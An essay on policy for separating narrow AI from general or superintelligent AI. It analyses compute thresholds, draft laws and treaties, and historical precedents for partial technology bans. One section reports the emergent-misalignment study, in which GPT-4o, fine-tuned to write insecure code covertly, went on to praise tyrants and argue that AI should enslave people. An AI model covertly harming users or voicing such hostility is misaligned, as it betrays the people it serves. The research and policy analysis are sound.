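Claude Opus 4.7's results are consistent with some success at selectively reducing cyber ability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that the model scored 64.3% on a difficult programming test, up from 53.4% for Opus 4.6, while thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports that its security ability was similar to Opus 4.6's. The same results could also come from an ordinary upgrade if the coding gains were in areas unrelated to security, such as building web pages.

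Anthropic could settle this by training two copies of a model the same way, applying the reduction to only one, and publishing both sets of scores. If the treated copy were much worse at exploits and equally good at coding, at least part of the exploit skill would be separable from coding. If coding fell as well, the size of the drop would show how much coding ability a society would lose by removing the skill.

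The evidence so far fits a mixture of Epoch's two worlds. Knowledge of viral vectors is fairly contingent, since a developer can leave it out and keep the rest. Skill at finding software flaws is much closer to deep, and to be sure of excluding it, a developer might have to accept a model that is worse at programming. This is presumably why ControlAI's bill also covers harmless abilities that improve dangerous ones. Developers rely mainly on filters and vetting for skills of this kind.

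### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a general model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's general model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and didn't mention the danger. On a selected set of open questions about other subjects, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as praising tyrants or arguing that AI should enslave people, while the original model gave none. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment.

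When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to teach a security class, the hostility did not appear, even though the assistant's code stayed the same. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the hostility. The model seems to have learned something about the sort of assistant that would secretly harm a user, and to have applied it well beyond programming.

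Betley's group added training that changed a model's behavior rather than its abilities, so their result doesn't show that removing virology training would make a model hostile. It does show that the subject of training examples is a poor guide to how widely they will affect a model's behavior. A developer who trained a model to give deliberately bad answers about exploits, hoping to weaken only that skill, would have particular reason to worry about effects on the rest of its behavior.

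Filtering out bad behaviour has had mixed results too. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, and some of the resulting models were easier to prompt into misbehaving than unfiltered ones. Those researchers thought a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is true of tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help a criminal, but not of scientific facts. Such tendencies need no precise knowledge, and a model can pick them up anywhere.

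Developers therefore need to test a model on much more than the ability they removed. O'Brien's group relied mostly on short questions with known answers, and Roland's on how well a model predicts text. A model could do well on both and still have changed as Betley's did, so its developer would also have to hold long, open conversations with it on subjects unrelated to viruses or code.

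## Can a law tell narrow systems from general ones?

Legislators have to describe in advance which systems a law covers, in words or numbers that an inspector can apply. Sometimes they have to do this before anyone has trained the systems, whereas a developer can test a finished model for months to find out what it does.

The main texts use different measures. A draft international agreement uses computation. The British superintelligence bill is based on what a system could do to the state and a short list of skills that might lead to such capabilities. Sanders and Casar's bill compares systems with people across many kinds of work. The European Union's AI Act, the only one of the four in force, uses both breadth and computation.

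### Counting operations

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Karnofsky criticised in 2012 under its earlier name. Their draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors from both countries would have to give written approval at the data centre before training began. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

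A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Governments could not stop people from running the published models, but they could try to stop large changes to them.

An inspector can estimate a model's training computation with the usual rule of thumb:

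FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. For each token, the network multiplies each weight by a signal and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per weight. Calculating how to change the weights takes about four more, because the training program must calculate how the penalty depends on each weight and on each signal passing between layers. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 63 times the monitoring threshold and nearly two thirds of the ban threshold, for a model small enough to run on a good laptop. With the same amount of text, the largest lawful model would have about 11 billion parameters.

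The formula can mislead an inspector who uses the wrong parameter count. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the 37 billion figure, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues quote. An inspector who used all 671 billion would overestimate the compute by a factor of about eighteen.

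Repeated data cause the opposite error. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, has 98 billion parameters and learned from 771 billion distinct tokens, which suggests 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP. But the model went through its data more than once, and the company reports a total of 1.07 × 10²⁴. ESM3 is well under the limit if only distinct tokens count and 7% over it if repeats count too, so a real agreement would need detailed counting rules.

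Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the resulting model can do, but they limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A numerical limit also leaves less room for dispute than a verbal description, which is why arms treaties often include one. Computation also requires hardware that inspectors can find. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft requires anyone with more computing power than those sixteen chips provide to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

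Like Aguirre's caps, these limits would allow more capable systems over time. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would in two years achieve what now takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than was used to train any of the three well-known open models they use for comparison. They set the limit low partly for this reason, and they would also restrict research that reduces the computation needed.

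### What the draft agreement does to narrow work

Aguirre's caps leave enormous room for specialised systems, but MIRI's limits are a thousand times lower, and some specialised systems exceed them. AlphaFold is within MIRI's limits. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is well above Aguirre's figure for it but only about a third of MIRI's monitoring threshold. GraphCast, the weather model, is close to that threshold, although its processors have the combined power of only about nine H100s, too few to require a monitored building. Evo 2, the DNA model, took about twice as much computation to train as MIRI's ban allows.

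The draft allows exceptions for cases like Evo 2. A technical body could authorise larger runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe, although either the United States or China could veto the decision. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead requires a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council, which is ten votes if everyone is present. No single country could block a cancer model under that rule, but its developers would have to persuade ten governments.

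"Medical technology" describes a use, so the phrase does not separate narrow systems from general ones. A company could apply to train a model on most of the web at 10²⁵ FLOP because it intended to sell the model to hospitals. The director-general could refuse, but would have to rely on judgement because the text gives no basis for refusing. MIRI's *Summary* describes the exceptions as being for "narrow safety or medical purposes". The word "narrow" would settle the matter, but it does not appear in the agreement itself.

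The research restrictions could affect narrow work even more than the limits on training do. The version on the book's website restricts any improvement to the methods behind the most advanced models that would make those models more capable or cheaper to develop. These methods include network designs, training algorithms and ways of selecting data, and engineers building a scan reader use many of them too. If the engineers found a way to train their network in half the time, it would probably also work for chatbots, and officials would have to decide whether to monitor the research or ban it. The text has no exemption for research on applications.

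The November agreement permits and encourages research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and other specific applications, as long as the work "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". This protects most of what a hospital laboratory does, such as collecting scans, adapting a known design and testing it on new patients.

The exemption works less well for the occasional important invention. In 2017, an official judging research by its application would have approved work on attention, the operation that AlphaFold's network relies on, as translation research. Yet Scher and colleagues give the transformer, the network design built on attention, as their example of a dangerous leap because, by one estimate, it reduced the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2. To stop the next such leap, officials would have to recognise a method's general uses before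 its inventors did. If they blocked methods out of caution, they would also hold back future narrow systems like AlphaFold.

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But they argue that without restrictions, dangerous training would eventually be possible on ordinary home computers, and governments would then have to monitor those computers or give up on preventing it. They also want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, with a research division that keeps revising them. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of rigidity, but the boundary would then depend much more on officials' continuing decisions than on the treaty's wording.

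### Power over the state

The British bill bans systems based on what they could do. ControlAI's draft of May 2026 defines artificial superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Out-Law quotes an almost identical definition from the bill as introduced. The definition does not mention intelligence, breadth or computation.

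A system that could only disable military and police communications might therefore count as a superintelligence despite being narrow, while a chatbot that knew more than any professor in every subject would not count if it posed no such threat. ControlAI has also promoted an amendment with a stricter test. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as systems that can autonomously "compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", so a system would have to meet all three conditions.

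Nobody can safely test whether a model could defeat the army, so the bill also covers "precursor skills", which evaluators can measure earlier and on a smaller scale. Ministers would have to list four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use it without meaningful human direction. A program that designs toxins for a chemist who makes each important decision would therefore not count, even if the chemist intended to kill people with them.

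Deliberately improving a precursor skill counts as facilitating superintelligence, and an individual convicted of that could go to prison for life. The developer could not argue in defence that the work was meant to do good, followed a voluntary code, or was a by-product of other research. This would restrict computer security work. A firm that trained a system to break into hospital networks, so that hospitals could repair them, would commit the offence if the system could work unsupervised. So would an intelligence service that trained such a system, because the relevant parts of the bill bind the Crown. A tool that needed a person to direct each important step would remain legal, and the security industry might accept that limit.

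A developer who improves a precursor skill by accident could be prosecuted under the bill for being reckless about the risk of developing superintelligence. A court would presume that the risk was substantial if the developer's work had materially improved one of the listed skills. Claude Opus 5 became far better than its predecessor at exploiting flaws in software, although Anthropic had avoided training it in security. If Anthropic had trained it in Britain under this bill, prosecutors could have relied on that presumption. They would still have had to show that Anthropic gave the risk too little thought, or took it when a reasonable developer would not have.

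Ministers would also have to require developers to identify and manage harmless abilities that are liable to produce "transferable gains" in the listed skills. The evidence on transfer suggests that ordinary programming is one of these. Depending on the regulations, managing it might mean a few extra tests or a limit on how well a public model may write code. The draft restrains ministers somewhat by making them publish their evidence that the precautions go no further than the threats require, and review it at least every six months. They would also have to keep the burden on each developer in proportion to the risk, so a company that makes only scan readers should have to do almost nothing.

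One part of the bill might restrict narrow tools in a way its supporters would not expect. It prohibits work aimed at letting AI systems carry out AI research with "material autonomy", which includes designing, training and testing other AI systems without a person approving each important stage beforehand. Google's program-writing system, which produced the Covid forecasts, chooses which version of a program to rewrite next on its own. If the finished programs counted as AI, building a system like Google's could be an offence, even though each program it wrote did only one job. Aguirre and other supporters of narrow tools might accept losing some of them this way, since they also worry about automated AI research.

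The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September. The UK Parliament (2026) calendar listed it as a Ten Minute Rule Motion, which lets a backbencher give a short speech proposing a new law. In his speech, quoted by Out-Law, Sobel said that AI promised "vast benefits for science, medicine" and prosperity, but that superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right" and could not be a tool. His answer to concerns about medical AI is that the bill is aimed at superintelligence. The bill's definition of superintelligence supports this, but its rules on skills and automated research apply well before a system reaches that level.

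*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government will not support the bill but is exploring narrower measures on national security. The government's general policy is to regulate what people do with AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) explained that the government wants to regulate the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use" because AI has so many applications.

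### Better than people at most things

Sanders and Casar's definition comes closest to the ordinary meaning of general AI. They announced their bill on 3 September (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and introduced it on the 23rd. The summary released with the announcement defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone can easily modify to do so. The definition also covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the American government.

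The sponsors had changed their description by the time they introduced the bill. Their press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* gives the same description.

The difference in wording could decide whether today's models are legal. Suppose officials list 100 kinds of mental work, and a model does better than people at 40 of them, equally well at 20 and worse at the rest. The earlier wording would ban the model because it matches or exceeds people at 60 kinds of work, which is surely a broad range, but the later wording would not, because it exceeds them at fewer than half. The result also depends on which people officials compare the model with. A model might write better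 contracts than the average adult but worse ones than a good lawyer, and neither wording settles which of them is the standard.

Neither description covers AlphaFold, however far it surpasses biologists, because predicting protein shapes is only one kind of task. The radiology assistant is again the difficult case. Its vendor can unlock the general model underneath, so the words about easy modification would cover the assistant if that model were capable enough. The later press release leaves those words out, perhaps only to save space. Without them, the vendor could argue that the law should judge the product as the hospital receives it.

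The law would also need to define "easily", because some modifications fall between changing a setting, which is easy, and training a new model, which is not. For example, a programmer might spend a few hundred dollars on fine-tuning to restore an ability that the developer had suppressed. If that counted as easy modification, many open-weight models would fall under whatever limit applied to their strongest possible version, and developers would have to test for abilities that their models did not yet show.

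The bill's pause on advanced AI development could affect narrow systems more than its ban does. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and the Los Angeles Times reports that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Neither the summary nor the press release gives a computation threshold, defines "advanced", or exempts single-purpose systems. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, so the makers of a large protein model would want to know whether the pause covered it before they started training.

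### The model and the product

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, avoids part of this difficulty by regulating models and products separately. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so a developer can't escape the rules by selling a general model as a medical product. The developer has duties because the model is general, and the vendor of a radiology assistant built on it has other duties because a medical device can hurt patients.

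"Significant generality" is vague, so the European Commission set a computing threshold in guidelines of July 2025. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines exclude models that do only one thing, such as transcribing speech or modelling the weather, even if their training took 10²⁴ FLOP. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and the developer has to evaluate it for dangers and report serious incidents. The developer can try to persuade the Commission that the presumption is wrong.

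By this test, the laptop-sized model in the worked example is general-purpose, because it writes text and took 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If the model is harmless, classifying it this way would burden its developer little, since the basic duties are mostly about documentation and copyright. The Act can therefore tolerate a rough boundary. MIRI's draft and the British bill need a much more accurate test, because a developer whose system is misclassified would be barred from training it under the draft and could go to prison under the bill.

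For some purposes, a law can treat a system as narrow if its interface is restricted. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, which deals with dangers such as encouraging users to harm themselves, exempts a video game character that can only talk about the game and cannot discuss subjects such as self-harm. The exemption applies even if the character runs on a general model, because the harm would come from the conversation. This approach would not work for a law about superintelligence, because the law's supporters worry about what the model could do if somebody removed the restrictions.

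### Four systems under four texts

AlphaFold 2 and ESM3 are both narrow systems, although ESM3 took hundreds of times more computation to train. Suppose the hospital's radiology assistant is a restricted interface to a new general model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and is good at programming. Suppose also that a small firm makes a dangerous specialist by training gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model that took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on cyberattacks until it can break into company networks by itself. The extra training takes 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could do in less than four days.

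| System | MIRI's draft agreement | British bill | Sanders and Casar's bill | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold 2 | Needs no permission | Outside the ban | Outside the ban | Not general-purpose |
| ESM3 | Illegal to train without an exception | Outside the ban | Outside the ban, but the pause might apply | Probably not general-purpose |
| General model behind a medical interface | Illegal to train without an exception | Depends on the model's attack skills | Depends on how capable the model is and how easy it is to unlock | General-purpose, with presumed systemic risk; separate rules for the medical product |
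| Hacking agent | Needs no permission | An offence to develop, even for defence | Probably outside the ban, but the new department could have the skill removed | No ban; the model rules mainly affect the original developer |

AlphaFold passes every test, so legislators can learn little from it about where the difficulties are. MIRI's draft would wrongly flag ESM3, and the consequences could be serious. The draft treats anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation as trying to build superintelligence. Other countries could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military force. Scher and colleagues would presumably reply that a protein laboratory should apply for an exception first, and that delaying a few protein models is acceptable if the alternative might be extinction. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely will find the delay harder to accept.

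Raising the limit to 10²⁵ FLOP would allow both ESM3 and the DNA model Evo 2, but it would also allow general models such as DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B. Lowering the limit would not help either. The laptop-sized chatbot took less than a third as much computation as Evo 2, so any threshold that allows Evo 2 also allows the chatbot. A computation threshold therefore cannot separate narrow models from general ones, though it can separate the largest general models from nearly everything else, which is mainly what advocates of thresholds want.

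The hacking agent is an example of the opposite weakness. MIRI's draft doesn't cover it because building one takes so little new training once a capable open-weight model exists. A fair defence is that the draft is about superintelligence and other laws deal with computer crime. MIRI also gives this sort of problem as a reason to act early, because a government that waits until dangerous models exist has to control how people run them as well as how developers train them. The British bill covers the agent because it tests for the skill itself, but it also covers the firm that wanted to protect hospitals.

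Legislators can combine tests. A ban on systems that are both general and above a computation threshold would exempt ESM3. A ban on systems that are either above the threshold or skilled at attacking computers would cover the hacking agent. Timing limits which tests they can use. An inspector can know the planned computation and data before training, but can measure skills only once the model is at least partly trained, and misuse only once people have it. A law that judged systems only by their skills would let a developer create a dangerous one before anyone could object.

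Training data may be a better guide to narrowness than these texts suggest. MIRI's draft already gives inspectors supervised access to all the data for a monitored run. They could confirm that a model would be trained only on protein sequences, or only on weather records, and such a model could not learn to write software or do legal work. With an automatic exception for models trained on single-subject data, ESM3 and Evo 2 would not have needed a diplomatic vote. Inspectors would still have to check for dangerous subjects, since a model trained only on data about viruses would also be narrow. Checking the data would also help little with the radiology assistant, whose underlying model was trained on much of the web.

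## Have societies taken one use of a technology and refused the rest?

Governments, scientists and churches have often tried to keep part of a technology and refuse the rest. Most countries with nuclear power stations have never built a bomb. The United States offered satellite navigation to everyone but kept its best accuracy from civilians for about ten years. Doctors can edit the genes in a patient's blood cells, while most countries forbid them to edit an embryo that will become a child. Some Amish churches allow computers that cannot reach the internet. China's last dynasty bought Western guns and ships but hoped to keep Chinese learning and government unchanged.

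### Reactor fuel and bomb fuel

Seven months after Hiroshima, five consultants to the US State Department considered whether the world could have nuclear power without nuclear weapons. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, concluded that work on the two was for much of its course "interchangeable and interdependent". A country could build everything its power stations needed and then switch to bombs, with only its own good faith to stop it. The consultants also had little hope for inspection alone, and dismissed the idea of outlawing atomic energy and enforcing the ban with "an army of inspectors roaming the earth".

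The consultants wanted an international authority to own everything dangerous, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. Countries would keep safer work, such as producing medical isotopes. The Soviet Union rejected a modified version of the plan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which most governments eventually joined, gave countries much more freedom. Its Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, which many members take to include enriching uranium. In return, members without bombs promise not to build any and let international inspectors check their nuclear material.

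A plant that makes reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb. About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need about 5%, and weapon designers prefer about 93%. The plant raises the percentage by removing other uranium atoms. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. If a plant could keep all seven, it would have to remove 860 others to reach 5%, and then only about 132 more to reach 93%.

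Real plants lose some uranium-235 in their waste, and the effort does not rise exactly with the number of atoms removed. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren calculates the true share of the effort that goes into making reactor fuel, using separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Making a kilogram of 5% fuel takes 7.29 units. Making a kilogram of 93% uranium takes 19.7 kilograms of that fuel, which required about 143.6 units (19.7 × 7.29), plus another 58 units of enrichment. Making the fuel therefore accounts for 143.6 of the 201.6 units, or 71%.

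A country in a hurry can reduce the remaining enrichment work by using more reactor fuel and leaving more uranium-235 in the waste. Carlson (2024), in *HALEU*, assumes that the waste contains 2% uranium-235, while Holdren assumes 0.3%. Under Carlson's assumption, the country needs about 50% more reactor fuel, but only 16% of the original work remains, compared with 29% in Holdren's calculation. If the country starts with the nearly 20% enriched fuel that some new reactor designs would use, about 6% remains. By Holdren's figures, the machines that supply one large power reactor could instead enrich enough uranium for about 15 simple bombs a year, or twice as many of a more efficient design.

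In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it described the test as a peaceful nuclear explosion. Supplier countries responded by forming a group to restrict exports of equipment that could serve both peaceful and military purposes.

The consultants of 1946 were right about the physics but too pessimistic about what countries would do. Few countries with nuclear power have built bombs. Most do not need enrichment plants because they can buy fuel. Iran's power reactor at Bushehr, for example, uses fuel that Russia supplies and later takes back. Much of the effort to prevent new bombs has gone into limiting who has enrichment plants, which are easier to detect than a government's intentions. But Iran also built its own plants, and by June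 2025, when the United States bombed them, it had 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. By Holdren's measure, that uranium was 97% of the way to weapons grade.

### The accuracy of GPS

The Global Positioning System (GPS) locates a receiver by timing radio signals from several satellites. A radio signal travels 100 metres in a third of a millionth of a second, so a satellite clock that is wrong by that much makes the satellite seem 100 metres nearer or farther than it is. From March 1990 the US military deliberately varied the clocks and altered the orbital data in the public signal, a practice called Selective Availability. Military receivers had keys that removed the errors. According to the official *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, 95% of the time civilian receivers were accurate to within about 100 metres and military receivers to within 21 metres.

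Civilians soon learned to cancel the error with a second receiver at a place whose position they already knew. Suppose this reference station is 20,200,000 metres from a satellite, but the signal gives a distance of 20,200,080 metres. The station broadcasts a correction of minus 80 metres for that satellite, and suitable receivers nearby apply it. This method, called differential GPS, gave positions accurate to between 1 and 7 metres, so it could be more accurate than the standard military signal.

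The workaround spread quickly, with help from part of the government. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) found that companies were already selling corrections across most of the populated world. The Coast Guard, the aviation authority and the Army Corps of Engineers were planning services that together would cover the whole United States, which meant federal agencies were preparing to pay for equipment to remove errors that the military was adding. During the Gulf War, the military had stopped adding the errors for about ten months because it did not have enough military receivers for its troops.

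The National Research Council committee thought the policy of degrading the civilian GPS signal "ultimately will fail". Any enemy able to build a GPS-guided missile could also install a small, hard-to-detect reference station in less than an hour. Russia's satellite system, GLONASS, also offered an undegraded signal. The committee recommended that the military jam all useful signals around a battlefield and let everyone else have full accuracy.

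President Clinton ended Selective Availability, the deliberate errors in civilian GPS signals, at midnight on 1 May 2000. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports that 95% of readings at a station in Kentucky fell within 45.0 metres on the last full day with the errors, and within 6.3 metres two days later. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, according to the official page *Selective Availability*.

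The United States still withholds its encrypted military signal, which nobody can use without a key, and it can jam the civilian signal in a war zone. The accuracy it removed from the public signal was much harder to withhold, because that signal contained nearly everything a user needed to restore it. GPS is therefore a discouraging precedent for selling a general-purpose model with some abilities suppressed, if customers have the weights and can restore those abilities cheaply. It is less discouraging for a developer that keeps the weights and serves customers from its own computers, which is closer to keeping the key to the military signal.

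Refusing full accuracy also gave other countries a reason to build their own systems. The National Research Council committee hoped ending the policy might prevent this, but Europe and China have since built rivals to GPS.

### Body cells and embryos

The most widely used gene-editing tool is an enzyme called Cas9. A short strand of RNA guides it to a matching stretch of DNA, which it cuts, and the cell's repair can disable or alter a gene. In November 2023 Britain licensed Casgevy, the first treatment to use this method, for sickle-cell disease and a related blood disorder. Doctors collect a patient's blood stem cells, a laboratory edits them, and doctors return them to the patient after chemotherapy. The patient's children do not inherit the change.

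If a doctor edits a newly fertilised embryo with the same tool, the resulting child may carry the change in nearly every cell and pass it on. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) found relevant policies in 96 countries. Seventy-five prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of them allowed exceptions. None of the 96 explicitly permitted it.

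In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China's guidelines had already forbidden the procedure, but violators faced little threat of punishment. The government later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

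The public learned of the twins after they were born, from a journalist's report and He's own publicity. Another doctor might have kept such births secret, so there may have been cases beyond the few that are known. But the prohibition has kept heritable editing out of ordinary medicine, even though laboratories around the world have the tool.

The ban on creating gene-edited children is easier to maintain than most prohibitions. Anyone who wants an edited child needs a fertility clinic, skilled staff and a woman willing to carry the pregnancy, and a regulator can take away the clinic's licence. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can have their embryos tested and implant an unaffected one, so few need editing. A country that allowed the procedure would also gain no military or economic advantage for decades, if ever.

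This could change if editing became safe enough for parents to want it for traits such as intelligence or height. More couples might then travel to a country that allowed the procedure, and a ban at home would do little to stop them. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced about $30 million in funding for research on editing embryos.

### Computers without the internet

The Amish have no single policy on technology. Donald Kraybill, Karen Johnson-Weiner and Steven Nolt describe a great variety of local practice in their book *The Amish* (2013). Each church district, a congregation of about 16 to 20 households, has its own rules. Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand* that members review these rules twice a year, before communion, and that every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. Much of the deciding happens between reviews. Somebody tries a device, the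 neighbours watch and discuss the results, and the church gradually accepts the device or eventually asks its owner to give it up.

The Amish worry more about becoming independent of one another than about machinery. Many Amish churches let a man hire a driver but forbid him to own a car, because a car owner can leave whenever he likes. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, Amish households installed telephones in the early 1900s, then collectively gave them up in 1910 after gossip on the lines caused quarrels. Families later shared telephones in booths at the ends of farm lanes so they could call a doctor or a customer.

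Amish builders began taking mobile phones to sites without telephone lines in the early 1990s, and many churches might have accepted phones that only made calls. Internet access changed the argument, because people could then watch films and pornography on their phones in private. In some districts, members replaced their mobile phones with a box that connects an old-fashioned handset to the mobile network but cannot send texts, show video or go online.

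In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes a version of this device from her three years of fieldwork. About 100 building crews left one settlement each day and needed to make calls. Their phone ran from a vehicle's cigarette lighter and was deliberately too bulky to carry around. The whole crew shared it, so other people could hear most conversations.

The computer with functions removed came from Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite whose church has similar concerns. The Inquirer's *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* (2026) reports that he has sold his machines since 2004 and now sells about 400 a year. They have programs for writing, spreadsheets, accounts and technical drawing, but no internet connection, games or music. He wanted every machine to be identical because ordinary computers in 50 homes would soon become 50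 different systems, and his own children would find uses for one that he had never thought of.

Some communities banned even this machine. More often, Hoover says, they adopted it, became dissatisfied because he would not add programs, made their own versions and "eventually drifted into the internet world." He expects a big split among the Lancaster Amish over smartphones. Ems repeatedly met people who owned a mobile phone despite a church rule against it. She thinks this reflects room for personal judgement within the community, while Hoover talks of loopholes. Either way, many users had the rejected function again within about twenty years.

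Hoover's machine closely resembles Doctorow's restricted appliances, but it has lasted better than most copy protection because its buyers want the restrictions. A restricted product might also work for a hospital that wanted to stop its staff from using a general-purpose model for other work, as long as most of the staff agreed with the policy.

The Amish also depend on people who do not share their rules. Hoover's machines run Linux and other free software written by outsiders, and WFDD's *Amish Community Not Anti-Technology, Just More Thoughful* describes an Amish company whose website is maintained by an outside marketing firm. Their experience shows only that a community can refuse a general technology while the society around it keeps developing it. If the whole society refused it, the software for Hoover's machines might not exist.

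### Western guns and Chinese learning

In the 1860s, after defeats by Britain and France and a long civil war, officials of the Qing dynasty began building Western-style arsenals and shipyards. They also had scientific books translated, but they kept the monarchy and an examination system that chose officials for their knowledge of the Confucian classics. A slogan later summed up the programme as Chinese learning for substance and Western learning for use. Its best-known defender, the official Zhang Zhidong, insisted in 1898 that Western science had nothing to do with the "investigation of things" in the classics, according to *The Dawn of Science as Cultural Authority in China*.

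The translator Yan Fu attacked the slogan in an open letter of 1902. He wrote that an ox has a body suited to carrying heavy loads and a horse has one suited to travelling far, but nobody has heard of an ox's body with a horse's use. He thought Western learning had a substance of its own, so China could not take its uses and attach them to something else. Ellul later made a similar claim about techniques in general.

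Events seemed to support Yan Fu. Japan destroyed China's northern fleet in the war of 1894–95, the government abolished the old examinations in 1905, and the last emperor abdicated in 1912. For about forty years, China had adopted Western techniques while keeping its own institutions. Many historians once agreed with Yan Fu that the programme had been impossible from the start. Mary Wright's *The Last Stand of Chinese Conservatism* (1957) argued that a modern state and a Confucian order had incompatible requirements.

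Later work makes the failure look less inevitable. The historian Benjamin Elman argues that people came to see the whole programme as a failure after the defeat, and that until the 1880s many observers rated China's main arsenal and shipyard above Japan's. His *"Universal Science" Versus "Chinese Science"* describes the translators at the Jiangnan Arsenal in Shanghai as scholars who connected the new sciences with Chinese learning. Other historians emphasise funding and command. The northern fleet bought no major warships after 1888, and China's other fleets mostly stayed out of the war.

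Japan complicates Yan Fu's argument, because Japanese reformers had a very similar slogan, "Japanese spirit, Western techniques". But they also introduced conscription, a constitution and a modern school system, so Japan may have succeeded partly because it did not follow the slogan strictly. The comparison suggests that a country can keep some of its institutions while adopting foreign technology, but that keeping those that train its officers and pay for its ships can do it great harm.

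The Qing programme is also the least similar of the five to withholding general AI. Its leaders wanted the most powerful technology available and refused the institutions that came with it, whereas supporters of narrow AI want to refuse the most powerful technology itself.

### Conditions that helped

Restrictions seem to last longer when breaking them requires scarce equipment, others can see a breach, users have an acceptable substitute, and rivals apply little pressure.

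| Case | Scarce equipment | Visibility of a breach | Substitute | Pressure from rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Enrichment and plutonium plants | Fairly high where inspectors have access | Imported reactor fuel; an ally's protection | Severe for a few countries |
| GPS accuracy | Satellites, but not correction stations | Low | Corrections that restored the accuracy | Growing, from other satellite systems |
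| Embryo editing | Fertility clinics | Low until someone talks | Embryo testing | Weak |
| Amish computing | Almost none | High for shared devices, low for phones | Plain computers and shared phones | Commercial |
| Qing reforms | Foreign ships and machinery | High | None that matched modern armies | Severe |

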